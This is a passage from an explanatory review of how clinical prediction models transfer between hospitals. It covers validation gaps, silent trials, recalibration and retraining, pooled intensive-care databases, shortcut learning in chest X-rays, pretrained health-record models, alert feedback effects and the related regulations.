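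Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) go further in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. They argue that no number of tests can prove that a model works in general, because patients and measurements vary between hospitals and change over time. One example is a model that predicts death from COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The average AUROC was 0.77, and the 95% prediction interval, the range to expect in a new group of patients, was 0.63 to 0.87. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths averaged 0.65, with an interval from 0.23 to 1.89. At a new hospital, the model might therefore predict about four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half as many. The hospital would have to test the model on its own patients to find out how accurate it is there.

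A local test needs enough patients with the outcome. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome category. At MetroHealth, where 1.8% of visits involved sepsis, collecting that many cases would take about 5,600 to 11,000 visits.

A hospital without enough data may have to rely on a test done elsewhere. Sperrin and colleagues call the difference between the two settings a validation gap and suggest reweighting the test results to match the hospital's own mix of patients. Suppose a model catches 80% of sepsis cases among surgical patients at hospital C and 60% among medical patients. If 70% of C's sepsis patients are surgical, the model catches 74% of cases overall. At hospital B, where 20% are surgical, the expected figure is 64%.

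This calculation assumes that the model catches the same share of surgical cases at both hospitals, which won't be true if B's surgeons order fewer tests. Someone who knows how both hospitals work can judge whether the assumption is reasonable, but C's results alone aren't enough to tell. Sperrin and colleagues also expect causal principles to help models work in more settings, but offer no data of their own on this.

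### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a hospital runs a model on its current patients without showing the predictions to clinicians, then compares the predictions with what happened. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) recommends considering a silent trial whenever a hospital introduces a model in a new clinical setting. Unlike a test on old records, a silent trial uses the live data feed, so it can reveal inputs that arrive too late to be useful. Care continues as usual, so the predictions can't change the outcomes, but the trial also can't show whether doctors would act on the alerts or whether patients would benefit.

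The recommendation belongs to a longer checklist for hospitals. A committee monitors the model and planned changes at the hospital, while frontline clinicians report predictions that look wrong. These are some of its entries:

| What has changed | Example | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis codes | After the switch to ICD-10, one in six diagnostic categories changed in frequency by more than 20% | Retrain if the old data can't be mapped to the new codes |
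| Clinical setting | A rheumatoid arthritis model's AUROC was 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital | Silent trial, then retrain or adjust with local data |
| Frequency of the disease | Pneumonia rates differ between hospitals | Recalibrate, and retrain if necessary |
| Payment rules | Recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost overnight in the US | Define the disease independently of billing |
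| Test ordering | A routine set of orders raises patients' risk scores | Retrain, or redefine the inputs |

Hospitals can use this list without drawing a graph, but it is a list of causes, and the right response depends on the cause. In the payment example, when hospitals began to record more sepsis, the reported death rate among patients with sepsis fell, probably because milder cases now counted. A hospital that saw only the falling death rate might conclude that its care had improved, or that its model had begun to overestimate the risk for everyone.

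Finlayson and colleagues also suggest using algorithms designed to make stable predictions, which several of them had helped develop. This is their least well-supported suggestion, because the evidence comes mostly from simulated shifts.

### When a new intercept is enough

The simplest update to a logistic regression changes only its intercept, a constant added to the weighted sum of the inputs. Raising the intercept multiplies every patient's predicted odds by the same factor, which is exactly the right correction if the disease has become more common and nothing else has changed.

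The model that predicts sepsis from rapid breathing alone comes from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis. Two other hospitals, where 20% do, want to use it. At the first of these, rapid breathing appears in 70% of patients with sepsis and 20% of those without, as at the original hospital. At the second, nurses count breaths differently and record rapid breathing in 70% of patients with sepsis and 50% of those without. Each of the two hospitals sets the model's intercept so that the average prediction is 20%.

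| | Original prediction | First hospital, updated | First hospital, true risk | Second hospital, updated | Second hospital, true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the sign | 28% | 47% | 47% | 33% | 26% |
| Without the sign | 4% | 9% | 9% | 5% | 13% |

At the first hospital, the update multiplies the predicted odds by 2.25 and fully corrects the model. At the second, it multiplies them by 1.26, but the model still underestimates risk for patients without the sign. Among the 460 such patients in every 1,000, it predicts 23 cases and 60 occur. Checking only the total would miss this error, because the model predicts 200 cases per 1,000 patients and 200 occur.

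The second hospital also needs to reduce the weight of the sign. A common next step is to multiply all the weights by one factor, chosen to bring the calibration slope back to 1. That would be enough here because the model has only one input. If a model had ten inputs and only one had changed, this would wrongly shrink the weights of the other nine. A developer who learned from the nurses that they counted breaths differently could re-estimate only the weight of that input, which takes fewer recorded outcomes than re-estimating all ten.

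Real models often lose calibration but still rank patients about as well as before. Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, performed in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 without a clear trend. Changing the intercept to cut the predicted odds of death by roughly two thirds would have corrected the average in 2011, but an intercept fitted in 2001 would have been out of date long before then.

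The appendicitis models show the limits of such an update. Appendicitis was more common in Düsseldorf than in Regensburg (76% of patients compared with 57%). Marcinkevičs and colleagues report that both sensitivity and specificity for the diagnosis fell at an unchanged threshold of 50%. Neither depends on prevalence if the disease looks the same in the data, so something other than prevalence must also have changed. A new intercept also does not change the order in which the models rank patients, so it could not have raised the AUROC of 0.85.

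### The cost of retraining

Full retraining can correct any number of changed relationships, even if no one knows which ones changed. Three Dutch hospitals each use a model trained on their own data to predict which intensive care patients will return or die after discharge from the unit. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* describes such local implementation as time-consuming and costly, and notes that hospitals with few patients may not have enough data. Sperrin and colleagues add that many local versions of a model are difficult to maintain.

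Which model works best depends on how much data the hospital has. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* compares models at a European university hospital with models from MIMIC. Simple models transferred more reliably than complex ones, which often fitted local patterns too closely. A simple local model was best when data were limited, and a complex one needed a large local dataset. Models or data from elsewhere helped only when local data were scarce or missing.

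Retraining doesn't remove the need to understand the records. If a hospital's coders miss most cases of sepsis, a model retrained there will learn to predict which cases get a code, and a test against the same codes will make it look accurate.

### Pooling intensive care databases

A model trained on data from several hospitals should depend less on the practices of any one of them. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues tested this in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), using 334,812 intensive care stays from a Dutch database, a Swiss one and two American ones (eICU and MIMIC). They trained neural networks to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis.

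Networks trained on one database were sometimes much less accurate on another. The largest drop in AUROC was 0.21, for a kidney injury model trained on the Dutch database and tested on eICU. Networks trained on three databases and tested on the fourth often did about as well as the network from the best single source. This is useful because a hospital can't know beforehand which single source would suit it best.

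Ranking improved more than calibration. The pooled models often overestimated risk, and differences in prevalence are a likely reason. Kidney injury occurred in 19% of the Dutch stays but in 37% of the stays in the other three databases combined. A new intercept might correct much of the overestimation, but only if prevalence is the main difference.

The researchers also tried five algorithms that favour relationships found at more than one hospital. None beat standard training consistently. A version of REx, the method that penalises unequal errors between hospitals, produced both the largest gain and some of the larger losses. These are its AUROCs for kidney injury:

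| Database left out of training | Standard training | REx |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.856 | 0.802 |
| Swiss | 0.683 | 0.754 |
| eICU | 0.804 | 0.656 |
| MIMIC | 0.835 | 0.746 |

A hospital that chose the method because of the Swiss result would probably have been disappointed. With only three training databases, the algorithms had little chance of identifying the stable relationships. But training on more hospitals would help standard methods too. Rockenschaub and colleagues cite earlier work on eICU, which covers 208 hospitals, where ordinary models already transferred well between US regions. They suspect this was because almost every test hospital resembled at least one training hospital.

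Their results also show that an external test can mislead if the model isn't compared with one trained locally. A sepsis model trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.749 in eICU and 0.769 in MIMIC, so it seemed to transfer without loss, but a model trained on MIMIC patients reached 0.824 in MIMIC.

### When another hospital's images do harm

Adding a hospital can also make a model worse. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used four public collections of chest X-rays and nine diagnostic labels to compare networks trained on one collection with networks trained on two. They tested both kinds on new images from the same two collections. They sorted these images into four groups, by hospital and by whether the patient had the disease, and recorded each network's accuracy in the group where it did worst.

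Adding the second hospital lowered this figure in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though half of the test groups came from the added hospital. When the researchers kept the number of training images the same, the share rose to 51%.

They attribute the losses to the shortcut that Zech and colleagues found in pooled pneumonia data, where recognising the hospital helps to predict the disease. A network that uses this shortcut should do better on sick patients from the hospital where the disease is common and on healthy patients from the other hospital, and worse on everyone else. This pattern appeared in 37 of the 47 cases. It is better evidence for the shortcut than the number of losses, because accuracy also depends on the threshold. Adding a hospital with few cases of the disease can lower all the predicted risks, so the network misses more sick patients even if it doesn't recognise any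 hospital.

Unlike the intensive care study, Compton and colleagues' study tested its two-hospital networks only at hospitals that had supplied training data, so its main result doesn't show how the networks would do at a third hospital. The result also doesn't contradict the finding that pooling raises the AUROC at new hospitals, because a model can rank patients better on average while performing poorly for one group.

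An obvious remedy is to discard images until the disease is equally common at both hospitals. This often helped, but in some cases training on the balanced data gave a worse result than training on one hospital's data or on both hospitals' unbalanced data. Balancing also loses data. In the collections that Compton and colleagues used, 6.8% of MIMIC's X-rays and 1.3% of the NIH's showed pneumonia. To equalise the rates, a developer would have to discard about four fifths of MIMIC's pneumonia cases or about four fifths of the NIH images.

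Balancing also deals only with the link between hospital and disease, not with departments or scanners inside each hospital. To decide what to balance, someone has to know what determined where patients were X-rayed.

### Pretrained health-record models

Since at least 2020, researchers have also pretrained large networks on the records of many patients, for instance by having the network predict the next entry in each record. A hospital can then train a simple model on the network's embeddings with few labelled cases. Such a network might transfer poorly if it learned one hospital's way of recording disease rather than general patterns of disease.

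In *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025) tested a network pretrained at Stanford on 14 tasks at Columbia University's hospital. For each task, they trained a logistic regression at Columbia on the network's embeddings. The Stanford network consistently did worse than the same kind of network pretrained at Columbia, and worse than ordinary models built for each task.

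Patients had on average 118 distinct recorded events a year at Columbia and 29 at Stanford, probably because Columbia's patients were sicker and the two hospitals had different recording habits. The result comes from one network and one pair of hospitals, because privacy concerns keep most pretrained networks from being public. Pretraining on Columbia's records took between 0.7 and 3 days on a single server, depending on the network, so a small hospital could probably rent the computing power to pretrain its own, but it couldn't obtain the millions of records.

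Local training also gave better results in two other studies. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026) describes a network pretrained at NYU Langone in New York and tested on Stanford records without any local training. For every condition, the best model trained on all of Stanford's labelled data had a higher AUROC than this network. *PULSE-ICU* (2025) describes an intensive care network pretrained on MIMIC that averaged an AUROC of only about 0.65 on three outside datasets. Further training on local outcomes raised this by 0.20 to 0.25. The pretraining may have made the local training more efficient, but the network was of limited use without local training.

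*EHR-R1* (2025) reports that its 72-billion-parameter language model for health records outperformed other language models of similar size on Stanford data that wasn't used to train it. None of the models had local training, so the comparison doesn't show whether a hospital would do better with a model of its own.

Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*. They used a network pretrained at Stanford to produce embeddings of patient records from an Italian hospital, then trained local models on these embeddings to predict length of stay. The best model explained 70.5% of the variation in log length of stay. Much of this may come from differences between departments, since the median stay was 2 days in surgery and 22 in rehabilitation. Within rehabilitation, the embeddings explained 33% of the variation, while a count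 of the patient's codes explained 36%. In oncology, the figures were 16% and 17%.

The researchers first had to translate the Italian hospital's codes into the network's vocabulary. They matched 98% of the diagnosis codes but only 36% of the drug codes, so the network could not use the other 64%.

Experts can help with such translation. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, represent each code together with the broader categories above it, so that a rare type of diabetes shares most of its description with diabetes in general. At ten eICU hospitals, the gap between the hospitals' embeddings fell from 74 to 51. But they didn't test whether predictions transferred better, and gaps measured in different sets of embeddings may not be comparable. As with the regrouped MIMIC records, the useful knowledge was about what the entries mean rather than what causes the disease.

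### When an alert changes the outcome

Testing and retraining both compare predictions with outcomes, but the outcomes change once doctors act on the predictions. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if a model leads to effective treatment, some of the events it predicted won't happen, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the treatment.

Suppose a model assigns a 40% risk of deteriorating to 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients and a 5% risk to the other 900. Both figures are correct in the silent trial. The hospital then turns on the alerts, and staff give the 100 patients a treatment that halves their risk.

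| | Silent trial | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Events among the 100 flagged patients | 40 | 20 |
| Events among the other 900 | 45 | 45 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Treating the patients the model flagged prevented 20 events, but the model now scores worse on the usual measures. It appears to overestimate flagged patients' risk by a factor of two, and this apparent error would be larger if the treatment worked better.

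Retraining on the new data would then be harmful. The new model would learn that such patients have a 20% risk. If the hospital's alert threshold were 30%, the alerts would stop, staff would no longer give the treatment, and the risk would return to 40%. A hospital could have this problem to some extent if it trained the second version of Epic's sepsis model on patients treated while the first version was raising alerts.

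The opposite can happen when doctors respond to a bad prognosis by withdrawing treatment. Suppose a model predicts that 60 of 100 very ill patients will die even with full treatment, and that 45 of 900 others will. Staff stop intensive treatment for the 100, and 90 of them die. The AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.83, although 30 more patients have died. Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) analyse such cases in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* and show that a model whose calibration is equally good before and after its introduction has not usefully changed any decisions.

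Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) conclude in *AI as an intervention* that developers should judge a clinical model by the causal effect of its use on patients' outcomes. A hospital could estimate this effect by randomly choosing which wards receive the model's alerts. In the first example, the hospital would find 40 events per 100 high-risk patients without alerts and 20 with them, and would keep the model. Such trials are rare. In the scoping review *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, only 5.8% of the records involved a randomised evaluation.

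A trial shows whether the alerts help, but the hospital still needs to update the model later. It could keep the silent trial's data as a reference, although these gradually go out of date. It could withhold alerts from a few randomly chosen patients, but this is hard to justify once it knows the alerts help. Or it could record the alerts and treatments and estimate the risk without treatment, as Schulam and Saria proposed. This estimate assumes that the records contain the doctors' reasons for treating. More data of the same kind can't replace causal knowledge here, because every new patient's outcome already includes the effect of the model.

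### What the rules require

Current rules mostly require developers to describe the setting of use and to have suitable data for it. Under TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 version of the main reporting guideline for prediction models, researchers should state the intended patients, purpose and users, and how the test data differ from the training data in setting, eligibility, outcome and inputs.

In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the British and Canadian regulators published principles for machine-learning devices. The principles call for data that represent the intended patients and for tests under clinically relevant conditions. The FDA also lets manufacturers seek approval in advance for planned changes, such as retraining.

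Under Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, the data for a high-risk system must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, some to 2 December 2027 and others to 2 August 2028.
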